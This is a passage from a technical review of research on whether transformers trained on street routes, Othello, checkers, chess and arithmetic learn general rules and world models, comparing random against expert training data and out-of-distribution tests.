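The tests also favour models trained on random data because Vafa and colleagues generated the histories from random walks for the route tests and random games for Othello. Such histories are familiar to a model trained on random data but mostly out-of-distribution for one trained on expert data. This is a fair test of whether a model has learned a rule, but a high score from a model trained on random data partly reflects performance on familiar sequences, so it is weaker evidence of a rule than it appears.

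### Where the random-walk model fails

The random-walk model did best of the three but still failed the compression test for half the states. The model scores 1.00 when the test compares only the next direction, so its errors appear later in the continuation.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of start and destination. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a direction that didn't exist, the algorithm added a false street, choosing the one that let the route continue for as long as possible. The resulting map included streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. For comparison, they randomly changed directions in correct routes at the model's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the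 model's errors weren't just random mistakes added to a correct map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model and dispute this conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They report that its activations do contain an accurate map, and that the model makes errors when it fails to track its position on that map. They also found a gap in the training data that helps explain the errors.

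The random walks used for training covered the streets thoroughly but almost never combined a long history with a distant destination. Random walks tend to stay close to where they began, so the destination was typically 9 moves from the start by the shortest route, compared with 32 in the routes used to draw the map. No training route has more than about 100 directions, so after 60 moves a random driver has at most about 40 left and seldom ends up 20 or more moves away. Positions with at least 60 moves driven and at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of all positions in routes like those used for training. They made up 5.4% of positions in the test routes, but 57.4% of the routes that left the street map did so at such positions.

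The same gap affects compression. Beckmann and colleagues took 60 pairs of 12-move histories, each pair ending at the same intersection, and changed only the destination. The model passed 98% of the time when the destination was 1 to 4 moves away, but 17% of the time when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Vafa and colleagues chose intersections and destinations at random from the whole map, so their score of 0.50 averages easy cases with cases that were rare in training.

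Compression is also a strict test. A pair of histories fails if a single item in any of 30 sampled continuations falls below the threshold. For distant destinations, the continuations had about 80 items, or about 2,400 predictions per pair. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 3,500 would fail half the pairs. But the test can also be too lenient, because two histories can lead to the same wrong continuations. Early in one training run, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.40 for a model that kept to the street map on only 1.8% of test routes.

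Some of the shortfall came from training rather than from the data. Vafa and colleagues trained on the random walks only once. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving after one pass, so they trained a narrower model on the same routes six times. They reported a compression score of 0.65, up from 0.50. When random detours replaced 75% of the model's choices, 85% of its routes were valid, up from 74%. A version trained to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item had a compression score of 0.71 and produced 95% valid routes under the same detours.

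Beckmann and colleagues retested these models with the original code and the harsher detours. The plain model scored 0.52 on compression, the same as the 2024 model, and the version with the extra objective scored slightly higher, at 0.56. The improvement on detours held up, with success rates of 78% and 79% against 63% for the 2024 model. Longer training therefore made the model more robust, but the best version still failed about a fifth of the routes with harsh detours.

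### Whether the amount of data explains the routes

The 2024 study used about 30 times as many random walks as shortest routes, and the model trained on the random walks had 17 times as many weights. The noisy routes help separate the effects of data quantity and model size from the effect of route type. There were ten times as many noisy routes as shortest routes, and Vafa and colleagues trained the large model on them too. The scores hardly changed, and the detour results were just as bad. More data and a bigger model didn't help while every route still headed efficiently for its destination.

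The noisy-route model also had more training than the random-walk model. It went through its data five times and processed about 8.4 billion items, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. Its routes were slightly longer on average, at about 55 items compared with 52 for the random walks. The remaining difference in amount is that there were three times as many distinct random walks as noisy routes.

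Beckmann and colleagues trained the narrow model on random walks and tested it at several points during training, which makes it possible to reverse that difference. Each update used 256 sequences of 256 items, so after 10,000 updates the model had seen at most 0.66 billion items, or about 12.5 million routes. The detour column gives the success rate when the tester replaced 75% of choices with the least likely legal direction.

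| Model | Distinct routes seen | Items processed | Success with detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy shortest paths, large model | 31 million | 8.4 billion | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random walks, narrow model, early | 12.5 million | 0.66 billion | 29% | 0.08 |
| Random walks, narrow model, late | 91 million | 19.7 billion | 77% | 0.48 |

The narrow model already handled detours far better than the large model trained on noisy shortest paths, even though it had seen fewer than half as many routes and received a twelfth as much training. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, because the narrow model is about the same size as the small model trained on shortest paths. Each has about 85 million weights in its layers, using the estimate that a transformer's layers contain roughly 12 × (number of layers) × (width)² weights. The kind of route therefore affects how well a model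 handles detours, separately from the amount of data. The early scores for compression are too close to support the same conclusion, and the comparison relies on a single training run.

The kinds of route differ in several ways. Random walks start at all intersections equally often, while taxi rides cluster where passengers are. Random walks also include wrong turns, loops and returns, so they reach each intersection by many different paths. None of these experiments changes only one of these features.

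### Equal numbers of Othello games

For Othello, the amount of data is a much bigger problem. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on different numbers of games from the two 2022 datasets. They tested each model on held-out games from the same source as its training data. The model had to produce a legal next move in one task and two moves in a row in the other. These are the error rates, in percent, for GPT-2 trained from scratch.

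| Training games | Human, one move | Random, one move | Human, two moves | Random, two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 78.5 | 76.3 |
| 20,000 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 34.7 | 70.8 |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6 | – | 43.6 |
| 2 million | – | 10.4 | – | 29.0 |
| All | 5.6 | under 0.1 | 28.1 | 5.2 |

"All" means roughly 113,000 human games and 23.8 million random ones. With 2,000 games, the two sources gave about the same result. With 20,000, the model trained on human games made fewer errors on both tasks. On the single-move task, this held for all seven kinds of model, whether or not they had been pretrained on ordinary text. Even 2 million random games gave a higher single-move error rate than 113,000 human games. Random games gave a near-perfect score only with the full set.

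Individual figures in this study are noisy. For one model pretrained on text, the error rate rose from 25% to 45% when random games increased from 20,000 to 200,000. But the advantage of human games at 20,000 games is too consistent to be due to chance.

It doesn't show that human games teach the rules better, though. Tournament players repeat openings and favour certain positions, so a new tournament game resembles the training games more than a new random game does. Heuristics that work in those familiar positions would be enough for a low error rate. The 2022 tournament model was trained on about 112,000 games, yet it scored zero on compression and failed most games after one detour. The missing comparison is a model trained on about 112,000 random games and tested with the same detours. Yuan and Søgaard didn't run detours or test models on the other kind of game, and Vafa and colleagues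 tested only the original pair of models. The claim that the source of the training data made the difference is therefore much less secure for Othello than for routes.

Checkers appears to be a counterexample. In *CheckersGPT*, Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024) trained models to predict games one character at a time, using either 22,607 human games or 16 million random ones. They sampled 100 games from each model and counted the legal moves before the first error in each. The best model trained on human games produced about 4,800 legal moves in total, while the model trained on random games produced about 100, or one per game.

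Two features of the experiment limit what this result shows. Both models trained for 600,000 steps with 100 sequences per step, enough to show each human game more than 2,600 times but each random game only about four times. The human-game model could therefore score well by reciting memorised games, which the count of legal moves doesn't exclude. The random-game model's one legal move per game is also surprisingly poor, because Joshi and colleagues report that a probe could recover the board position from its activations about as well as from the human-game model's. A fault in training or sampling could explain this combination more easily than a general weakness of random data could. The result does show that a large random dataset doesn't guarantee legal play.

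A fair comparison needs equal numbers of games from each source and tests that favour neither. Balogh and Jelasity came closer to this in chess, using datasets that included 500,000 high-quality games and 500,000 random ones.

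## Chess: a mixed result for random games

The Othello model trained on tournament games may have failed because it had too few games, rather than because people played them. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested this explanation with chess, for which billions of human games are available. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set. The models read each game as text and predicted the next character.

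The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all those in the training data by the twentieth move, so memorised games can't explain the result. A probe recovered the contents of a square from the activations with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained network. For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen then edited the encoded board to remove a piece that the model was about to move, and checked whether the model's new moves were legal on a board without that piece. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 41% to 92%, although it also blurred the positions of other pieces.

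A model can learn to track a board from human games alone if there are enough of them. But Karvonen didn't train a model on random games, so this result doesn't show whether human games are better or worse than random ones for learning to track the board.

Karvonen's larger model scored 70% against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from the normal starting position, but only 17% when each game began with 20 random moves. A heuristic may have failed outside familiar positions, or the model may have predicted weak moves in these games. It predicts the moves of players at many levels, and a probe for playing strength classified 99.4% of games with random openings as games between weak players. When Karvonen added to the activations a vector that separates strong players' games from weak players' games, the score rose to 43%, recovering about half of the loss. A drop in playing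 strength is therefore poor evidence about whether the model learned the rules.

### Twenty-four models and five opponents

Balogh and Jelasity compared human and random chess games directly. They trained 24 GPT-2-type models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. The three random datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games. The three curated datasets contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games in which Stockfish plays White against engines of varying strength, and Karvonen's 16 million Lichess games. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's turn as one move.

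Two of the objectives are predicting the next item and predicting all the legal moves at once. The other two add to each of these an output layer that predicts the board position.

To test for soundness (never answering legal moves with an illegal one), Balogh and Jelasity let the model play Black, always choosing its most probable move, against five opponents that make only legal moves:

- The random opponent picks any legal move.
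- The self-play opponent picks the legal move that the model considers most probable.
- The detour opponent picks the least probable legal move, as in the harsher detour tests on Othello and street routes.
- The board-error opponent picks the move after which a probe decodes the board least accurately.
- The look-ahead opponent picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

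Every opponent played 1,000 games against every model, and each game started from a different ten-move opening in that model's training data. A model failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over.

None of the 24 models is sound, although many look sound by the usual measure. The next-item models trained on the three largest datasets chose a legal move 99.8% to 99.9% of the time on held-out games. But the look-ahead opponent made the model trained on 10 million random games fail in 97% of games and the Lichess model fail in about 38%.

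### Longer games give more chances to fail

The results against the random opponent seem to contradict the common claim outright. These are the figures for ordinary next-item training.

| Training games | All failures | Games with an illegal move | Average moves played | Illegal moves per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4% | 60.9% | 79.0 | 0.77 |
| 2 million random | 85.4% | 29.8% | 92.9 | 0.32 |
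| 10 million random | 67.3% | 9.3% | 106.5 | 0.09 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82.3% | 72.4% | 65.4 | 1.11 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 14.9% | 12.1% | 51.8 | 0.23 |
| 16 million Lichess | 10.7% | 4.9% | 50.4 | 0.10 |

The model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67.3% of games, about six times the Lichess model's rate of 10.7%. Most of the random-game model's failures were not illegal moves. It wrongly predicted the end of the game in 16.4% of games, and these errors and illegal moves together account for only 25.7%. For the Lichess model, the same two kinds of failure account for 7.3%, which is most of its total.

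Balogh and Jelasity don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that their breakdown leaves out failures after move 150. No training game was longer than that, and many of the models suddenly become unreliable beyond it. Consistent with this, the unexplained share is largest for the models whose games last longest.

Game length also distorts the comparison of illegal moves. A model trained on human games learns to play for a win, so its games against a weak, random opponent end early. Training on random games doesn't teach a model to aim for checkmate. That model's games lasted twice as long, so it had twice as many chances to make an illegal move.

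The last column corrects for this by dividing the share of games with an illegal move by the average number of moves played. This calculation uses Balogh and Jelasity's figures but is not in their paper. The rates for the two largest datasets are almost the same, at 0.09 and 0.10 illegal moves per hundred moves. These rates are based on only 93 and 49 illegal moves, so the difference is well within chance. The calculation is rough because the averages include any moves after the 150th, which probably makes the random-game model look slightly better. On the other hand, that model's long games include late positions that seldom came up in the Lichess model's games.

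When each model was trained on 500,000 games, the one trained on random games made 0.77 illegal moves per hundred moves played, compared with 1.11 for the one trained on high-quality games. The Othello studies lacked a comparison at equal size, but this one isn't perfectly equal either. The random games are longer, so they contain 29% more moves in total. The high-quality dataset also has fewer late positions because 94% of its games end early, mostly when a player resigns or both agree to a draw.

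A random opponent also creates the kind of position that a random-game model has seen in training. Self-play is fairer in this respect because it keeps each model close to the moves it predicts. With 500,000 games, the random-game model still made fewer illegal moves in self-play, at 0.60 per hundred compared with 0.99 for the model trained on human games from Lichess. With the largest datasets, the Lichess model made fewer, at 0.04 per hundred compared with 0.13. Against a random opponent, the two models trained on the largest datasets did about equally well.

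Random games were clearly better for learning to recognize when a game is over. Balogh and Jelasity tested the models on 11,000 games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, and counted a success if the model predicted the end after the final move and nowhere before. The model trained on 10 million random games succeeded in 68% of them, and the Lichess model in 31%. The model trained on Stockfish games, which all end by the rules, succeeded in only 25%, so the many resignations in the Lichess games don't seem to explain the gap.

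### Starting the Lichess model from random positions

The openings in the main test came from each model's own training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess model did well because its strong play kept the games in familiar positions. They therefore repeated the test with random openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves.

| Opening | Failures against random opponent | Failures against look-ahead opponent |
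|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a human game | 11% | about 38% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The first increase is the most informative because the game starts only ten moves later than in the main test. After 60 random moves, the game is also much closer to the 150-move limit, so some of the extra failures may come from length rather than the strangeness of the position.

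The Lichess model had therefore not learned a procedure that works equally well over the whole state space. It still failed less often than the model trained on 10 million random games, which had failure rates of 67% and 97% from its own ten-move random openings. But the totals have the same problem with game length, and Balogh and Jelasity don't give a breakdown for this test. They also didn't test a random-game model from human openings.

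### Showing the model every legal move

Training a model to predict all legal moves lets it distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, which training on strong games alone doesn't. A move consists of the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The training target gives equal probability to every starting square with a piece that can move, and then to every square that piece can reach. At the start of a game, ten squares hold a piece that can move (eight pawns and two knights), so each gets a probability of one tenth. If the pawn on e2 moves, e3 and e4 get one half each.

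Every training position now shows which moves are illegal, much as the labels in the easier of Gold's two cases show which strings are invalid.

Total failures make the new objective look far worse than the share of games with an illegal move does. The Lichess model trained with it failed in 91% of games against the random opponent, compared with 11% under the old objective. A model trained this way no longer plays to win, so its games run on towards move 150, where it breaks down.

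| Training games | Games with an illegal move | Average moves played | Illegal moves per 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 76.2% | 80.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 million random | 34.6% | 112.2 | 0.31 |
| 10 million random | 6.2% | 131.3 | 0.05 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 98.9% | 49.4 | 2.00 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 17.8% | 129.1 | 0.14 |
| 16 million Lichess | 15.1% | 131.7 | 0.11 |

The last column is again calculated from the published figures. Compared with next-item training, the objective lowered the rate for the 10 million random games and the Stockfish games, left it about the same for Lichess, and raised it for both small datasets.

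It also removes game length as a confound in the comparison between the two largest datasets, whose games now average 131.3 and 131.7 moves. The Lichess model made an illegal move in more than twice as many games as the random-game model, even though it was trained on more games and more moves. With 500,000 games of each kind, the rate was again about twice as high for human games.

Both models are trained on all the legal moves in every training position, so the remaining difference must come from which positions and move sequences the data contain. This is the study's strongest result in favour of random data. However, it depends on a test in which play is close to random, because the model now gives legal moves similar probabilities.

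Labelling the legal steps is not enough, because the labels don't show where an unusual step leads. In the six-junction town, the thirty usual routes visit every state, so the new objective would show a model all 70 legal steps instead of 30. A modified count predictor could still fit these data perfectly. It would work out the usual route from the start, count the directions so far, look up the junction that the usual route has reached by then, and output all the streets there. After a detour, it would look up the wrong junction.

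### The breakdown after move 150

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from the sudden failures after move 150 that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board, since such a representation wouldn't depend on the length of the game. The models' design suggests a simpler cause, because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for places beyond the end of the longest game. Even a model that tracked the board perfectly would receive meaningless input at those places.

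A second set of 24 models supports this explanation. These use the LLaMA design, which encodes each place in the sequence by rotating vectors through fixed angles, so it doesn't need a learned vector for each place. Some of these models continued to play legally beyond move 150, especially those trained on all legal moves. None was sound either, and they made more of their errors before the limit than the first set did. A model can therefore fail at unfamiliar lengths because of how it encodes place, so such a failure doesn't settle whether it has learned the moves of chess.

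### A board that the model encodes but doesn't seem to use

Balogh and Jelasity found little connection between the boards that their probes decoded and the moves that the models chose. If a model relied on the decoded board, errors in that board should cause illegal moves. The board-error opponent made the probe much less accurate, but it caused the next-item Lichess model to fail in only about 6% of games, fewer than the random opponent did. Of the illegal moves it did provoke, only 19% were legal on the decoded board for the Lichess model and 14% for the model trained on 10 million random games. Errors in the decoded board therefore can't account for most of the illegal moves.

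They also calculated the direction in which the activations would have to change to improve the decoded board, and the direction that would improve the predicted move. In all 24 models, the two directions were almost perpendicular.

When trained alongside the model, the extra output layer identified the pieces on the board almost perfectly for the larger datasets, with 99.99% correct under next-item training on Lichess games. But the Lichess model's failure rate against the random opponent only fell from 11% to 8%, and the rate for the model trained on 10 million random games rose slightly. Balogh and Jelasity call the effect negligible. It was larger in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random moves, the Lichess model failed in 34% of games with the extra layer and 50% without it. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the difference could be partly chance.

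The two studies looked at different layers, which may explain why these findings seem to conflict with Karvonen's successful edits. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen found that the board was most readable three quarters of the way through each model, at the sixth of eight layers in the smaller one and the twelfth of sixteen in the larger. After Karvonen edited only the most effective layer of the smaller model, 85.5% of the new moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 42.5% after editing only the last layer and 41.0% with no edit.

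One would expect this if the model works out the board in the middle layers, uses it there to select a move, and still carries a copy in the last layer that no longer affects the choice. In that case, Balogh and Jelasity's results show that a readable board in the last layer is not evidence that the model is sound, but they do not show that the model never used a board.

### A model that receives the position

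A model that reads only moves must work out the current position and apply the rules to it. A failure at either task can produce an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type and found that only two types, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate that the model had the wrong position. The most common errors included moving a piece that had no legal move, for example because it couldn't stop a check, and a mixed group of errors such as jumping over pieces or castling illegally. Either a wrong position or a poorly learned rule could cause any of these common errors.

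Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, removed the first task by giving the model a written description of each position. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to choose Stockfish's best move, using about 525 million positions from human games on Lichess. They had excluded every position that can only arise through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, to test the model on positions it had definitely never encountered.

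| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles and positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% |
| Two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour | 97.6% |
| More pieces of one type than a side starts with | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions outside the Chess960 variant | 97.0% |
| Starting positions of Chess960, a variant with shuffled pieces | 96.5% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% |

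The model also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Its moves were legal 96% of the time, even though every training position had two kings. But they were often poor, and the model finished last in a tournament against weakened engines, so the rules carried over better than the strategy.

Each position in the training data came with a single move, chosen by a strong engine. The model still learned how the pieces move well enough to apply this to boards that could not occur in training. Across hundreds of millions of positions, the engine's choices include rook moves in every direction and over every distance, so the data cover how a rook moves even though they show only one legal move for each position.

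The results can't be compared directly with the attacks on move-reading models, because Mészáros and colleagues checked one move per position and no opponent was looking for weaknesses. At an error rate of 3% per move, most games would contain an error within a few dozen moves. But their boards are far stranger than any that random play normally produces. In complete games starting from shuffled Chess960 positions, 99.4% of the model's moves were legal.

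### Tracking the position outside human play

If applying the rules carries over this well, models may need broad data mainly to learn to track the position. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, tested tracking separately, without requiring models to choose moves. They trained models on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move, including castling rights and move counters, and counted an answer as correct only if every part was right.

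The three test sets are new human games, complete random games, and random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones. The complete random games average 328 moves, compared with 69 for the human games. The table shows the share of positions that transformers of different sizes got exactly right.

| Weights | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Complete random games |
|---|---|---|---|
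| 3 million | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| 8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| 18 million | 99.86% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| 37 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |

The largest transformer's error rate was about 65 times as high on random games as on human games of the same length. Its accuracy on human games was still 99.95% for positions that never occurred in training, so memorised positions don't explain its success there. All 1,968 different moves in the random games also occur in the training data, but not in such unusual sequences. The errors on random games therefore come from a combination gap rather than from unknown moves, and this gap affects tracking even when the model receives the correct position as a training target after every move.

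But 97.4% is high for a model trained only on human games. Errors accumulate over a game, so the largest transformer tracked only 77% of the shortened random games without a mistake. In the complete games, its accuracy fell from 90% between moves 80 and 100 to almost zero after move 400. Training on human games therefore produced tracking that mostly works for random games of ordinary length but fails in very long ones.

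Architecture also affects tracking. Walker and Lyons trained recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every move instead of looking back over the whole game. The best of these, trained on the same data, reached 99.0% on the shortened random games. Every model in the study was trained on human games, so the results don't show whether training on random games would have closed the gap.

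### Check as a rule that also needs examples

Some rules of chess also need coverage in the training data. The four illegal moves that Mészáros and colleagues observed on puzzles with promoted pieces all involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its own king to attack. The model had the correct position and followed the rule for how the piece moves, but didn't combine this with the rule against exposing the king. These errors occurred in only 4 of 342 puzzles with a pinned piece.

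In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) removed one part of the rules from the training data by using only Lichess games in which no check occurs. They then tested the models at the first check of other games. To find out whether the models' preferences depended on the position, they compared the same two moves on pairs of boards. One move was legal on the first board, and the other on the second. A model that had learned only which moves are generally popular would prefer the same move on both boards.

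Their largest model trained on games without checks, with 163 million weights, ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 78% of pairs, compared with 93% to 97% for models trained on ordinary games. It had therefore learned much of how to answer a check from games that contained none. Such games still provide indirect evidence, because players don't move pinned pieces or put their own kings under attack.

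However, learning to answer one kind of check did not teach a model to answer every kind. A player can answer a check by moving the king, capturing the attacker or blocking its line, but nothing can block a check by a knight. Marosi and Antal gave a smaller model 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. In new positions of this kind, the probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%, but in positions where only a block was legal, it fell from 39% to 35%. The same number of examples of blocks raised the probability in those positions to 89%. Each result comes from a single training run, and there were only 92 test positions for blocks, but a change from 39% to 89% is too large to be explained by the choice of positions.

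Training data therefore needs to cover more than what the model needs for tracking. The basic moves of the pieces occur in almost every kind of game, so the model learns them well even from narrow expert data. But blocking a check depends on several pieces at once, and the model needed examples of blocks even though it had already seen each piece move in many other positions.

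## Arithmetic: removing and reweighting parts of the number grid

The sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 form a grid of 10,000 cells, so researchers can choose exactly which sums to leave out of training. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), Hu, Tang and colleagues removed the square of 441 sums in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 (continued its training) on the rest, which is more than 95% of the grid.

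### A hole in the addition table

When the model trained on a random 70% of the grid, it got every held-out sum right. When the square was removed instead, the model trained on far more sums but got many of those inside the square wrong. The errors were in the middle of the square, not near its edges.

The hole also appeared when Hu and colleagues moved the square, enlarged the grid and the square together, or balanced how often each number occurred in training. It appeared in base-9 addition, a linear formula, a word problem about chickens and rabbits, and modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. Modular addition matters because other researchers had found small transformers that solve it with a general method based on angles. Hu and colleagues repeated one of those experiments, modulo 59. Training on a random 80% of the table was enough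 for perfect accuracy, but all five networks trained on the 92% outside a square had a hole inside the square.

GPT-2 did more than memorise sums, though. When the removed square covered only the numbers from 45 to 55, the model answered every missing sum correctly, including 50 + 50, which is six steps from the nearest training example.

Pretrained models did better, but their results are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5, trained on base-9 addition with 18.5% of the grid missing, got 97.5% of the missing sums right, compared with 99.98% on a random split. Llama-2-7B showed no clear hole in base-9 addition after ordinary pretraining, but a hole appeared when the letters A to I replaced the digits. Hu and colleagues suspect that pretraining had given the model habits suited to familiar digits rather than a general ability to learn rules. The pretraining data may also have included some of the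 "missing" sums.

### Unit rules and missing steps

A person who adds in columns also relies on memorised facts, such as 2 + 7 = 9, which Hu and colleagues call unit rules. By their definition, a model reasons by rule if it needs only a finite set of unit rules that a training set of reasonable size can easily cover. A model that can answer 42 + 57 only after seeing that exact sum would need a separate fact for every sum.

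By this standard, removing the square takes away individual steps of column addition as well as whole sums. Column addition needs 200 facts, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. In two-digit sums, a carry can only enter the tens column. The square contains every sum of two numbers in the forties or fifties, so the training data never include the steps 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 or 5 + 5 + 1.

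These gaps became visible when Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out its working column by column. The hole became two triangles, and the model could now solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires the step 4 + 4 + 1. Hu and colleagues report that the model succeeded when every step had occurred in training and failed otherwise. They take this as evidence that it hadn't learned a rule, since anyone who understands carrying can work out 4 + 4 + 1 without an example. But the result also means that the training data lacked some of the steps, despite containing over 95% of the sums. Missing steps don't explain every error, because models that wrote out their working did worse on the smaller square than GPT-2 did when answering directly, even though removing that square leaves all 200 facts in the training data.

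Hu and colleagues wrote the rule into the training examples. Each input included a short program for adding digit by digit, and the model had to repeat each line as it executed it. After training on sums of one to five digits, Llama-2-7B solved 91% of nine-digit sums, compared with less than 40% when trained on ordinary column-by-column working. GPT-3.5 stayed above 95% accuracy on sums of up to 12 digits after training on only 100 examples.

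Removing the program from the input made little difference as long as the model still recited the lines in its output, but accuracy fell sharply without the recitation. The benefit therefore seems to come from splitting a long sum into small, labelled steps that short sums already contain. The remaining errors were mostly slips in basic operations, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

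### How much of the table a network needs

Other experiments remove cells at random instead of in a block. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had to learn even the order of the numbers from the examples. A network trained on half the table fitted those examples almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalization "grokking".

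The delay depends on the share of the table in the training data. One table lists the results of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the training data included around 25% to 30% of this table, removing one more percentage point increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%, while the time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. At that rate, removing five points would make generalizing take five to eight times as long. But for the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, networks failed to generalize within the training budget even with 95% of the table.

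*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes the same threshold for modular addition. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, the model memorized them and stayed below 50% accuracy on new ones. Above the threshold, the time to generalize fell from 3,500 steps to 500, which was about as long as the model took to fit the training examples. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that the threshold is a smaller share of the table for wider networks.

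*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) explains the threshold with a toy network for ordinary addition. The network gives each number a position, adds the two positions and converts the total into an answer. Suppose the training data include 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which have the same answer. If the network gives different answers for different totals, it can fit both examples only by making their totals equal, which puts 1 halfway between 0 and 2. In the same way, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 put 2 halfway between 1 and 3. The four numbers are then evenly spaced, so 0 + 3 has the same total as 1 + 2. A network that has learned 1 + 2 = 3 will therefore also get 0 + 3 right without having seen it.

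Liu and colleagues calculated that, for the numbers 0 to 9, a random sample becomes likely to determine the spacing of all the numbers once it contains about 40% of the sums. Trained networks began to generalize at about the same share. In this account, generalization depends on which sums the data contain, and the share only affects how likely a random sample is to include a set that determines the spacing.

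If GPT-2 worked like the toy network, it should have had no hole. For every number *n* from 2 to 99, the training data outside the square contain *n* + 0 and (*n* − 1) + 1, which is enough to space all the numbers evenly. Every answer that occurs inside the square also occurs outside it. The remaining data therefore determine all the missing answers for a network that must add two positions, but GPT-2's design doesn't force it to add positions.

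### What a random split can't show

Random gaps are much easier to fill than a removed block. If a random half of the table is in the training data, an interior cell has a 1 in 256 chance of having no training example among its eight neighbours. But the centre of Hu and colleagues' main square is 11 steps from the nearest training sum. The square is also a combination gap, because each number from 40 to 60 occurs often in training but never with another number from that range. Combination gaps matter even in the grokking experiments, where the symbols have no built-in order and distance in the table is meaningless to an untrained network.

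A high score on a random split therefore rules out plain memorisation, but it doesn't show that the model has a procedure for the whole table. In the modulo 59 experiments, networks trained on a random split got a perfect score, while networks with the same design and training settings did poorly in the square removed from their training data. This failure doesn't prove that the networks trained on random splits had failed to learn the rule, because removing the square changes the training data and may have led to a different procedure. The test shows that learning a general procedure depends on where the examples lie as well as how many there are.

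Studies of grokking still use random splits. For example, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) trains on a random half of the table for addition modulo 97, and *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on a random fifth.

### Carries that random sums almost never contain

Even without a deliberate gap, random sums leave out some important cases, such as carries that run through many columns. Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of 100 cases, and this starts a carry. In another 10 cases they add up to 9, the only sum for which an incoming carry determines whether the column passes one on. The probability that a carry starts in the units column and runs through the next *k* columns in this way is therefore 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ.

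| Columns the carry runs through | Frequency in random sums |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 5 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 2.2 billion |

A test of a million random ten-digit sums would almost certainly not include one where a carry runs all the way from the units digit to the leading digit, so a model could get every such sum wrong and still have a perfect score.

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) reports a failure of this kind. The Neural GPU is an older, non-transformer design that applies the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. The trained models solved more than 99% of random sums much longer than those in training, but were unreliable when a carry ran through many digits. In binary, the chance of a carry running through *k* digits is 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests wouldn't reveal a failure that begins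 at about 20 digits. Adding sums with long carries to the training data didn't solve the problem for this design.

Adding sums with long carries to the training data did help transformers. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe an earlier one-layer model that answered 901 to 555 + 446 because it didn't pass the carry through the middle column. They trained networks with two or three layers on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, checked which sums early versions got wrong, and added more sums with long carries to the training data. Of their 46 models, which covered addition, subtraction or both, 29 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. The accurate addition models could solve 5555555555 + 4444444448, where the carry runs through nine columns. The earlier model differed in depth as well as data, so comparing it with the new ones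 doesn't show how much the added sums contributed.

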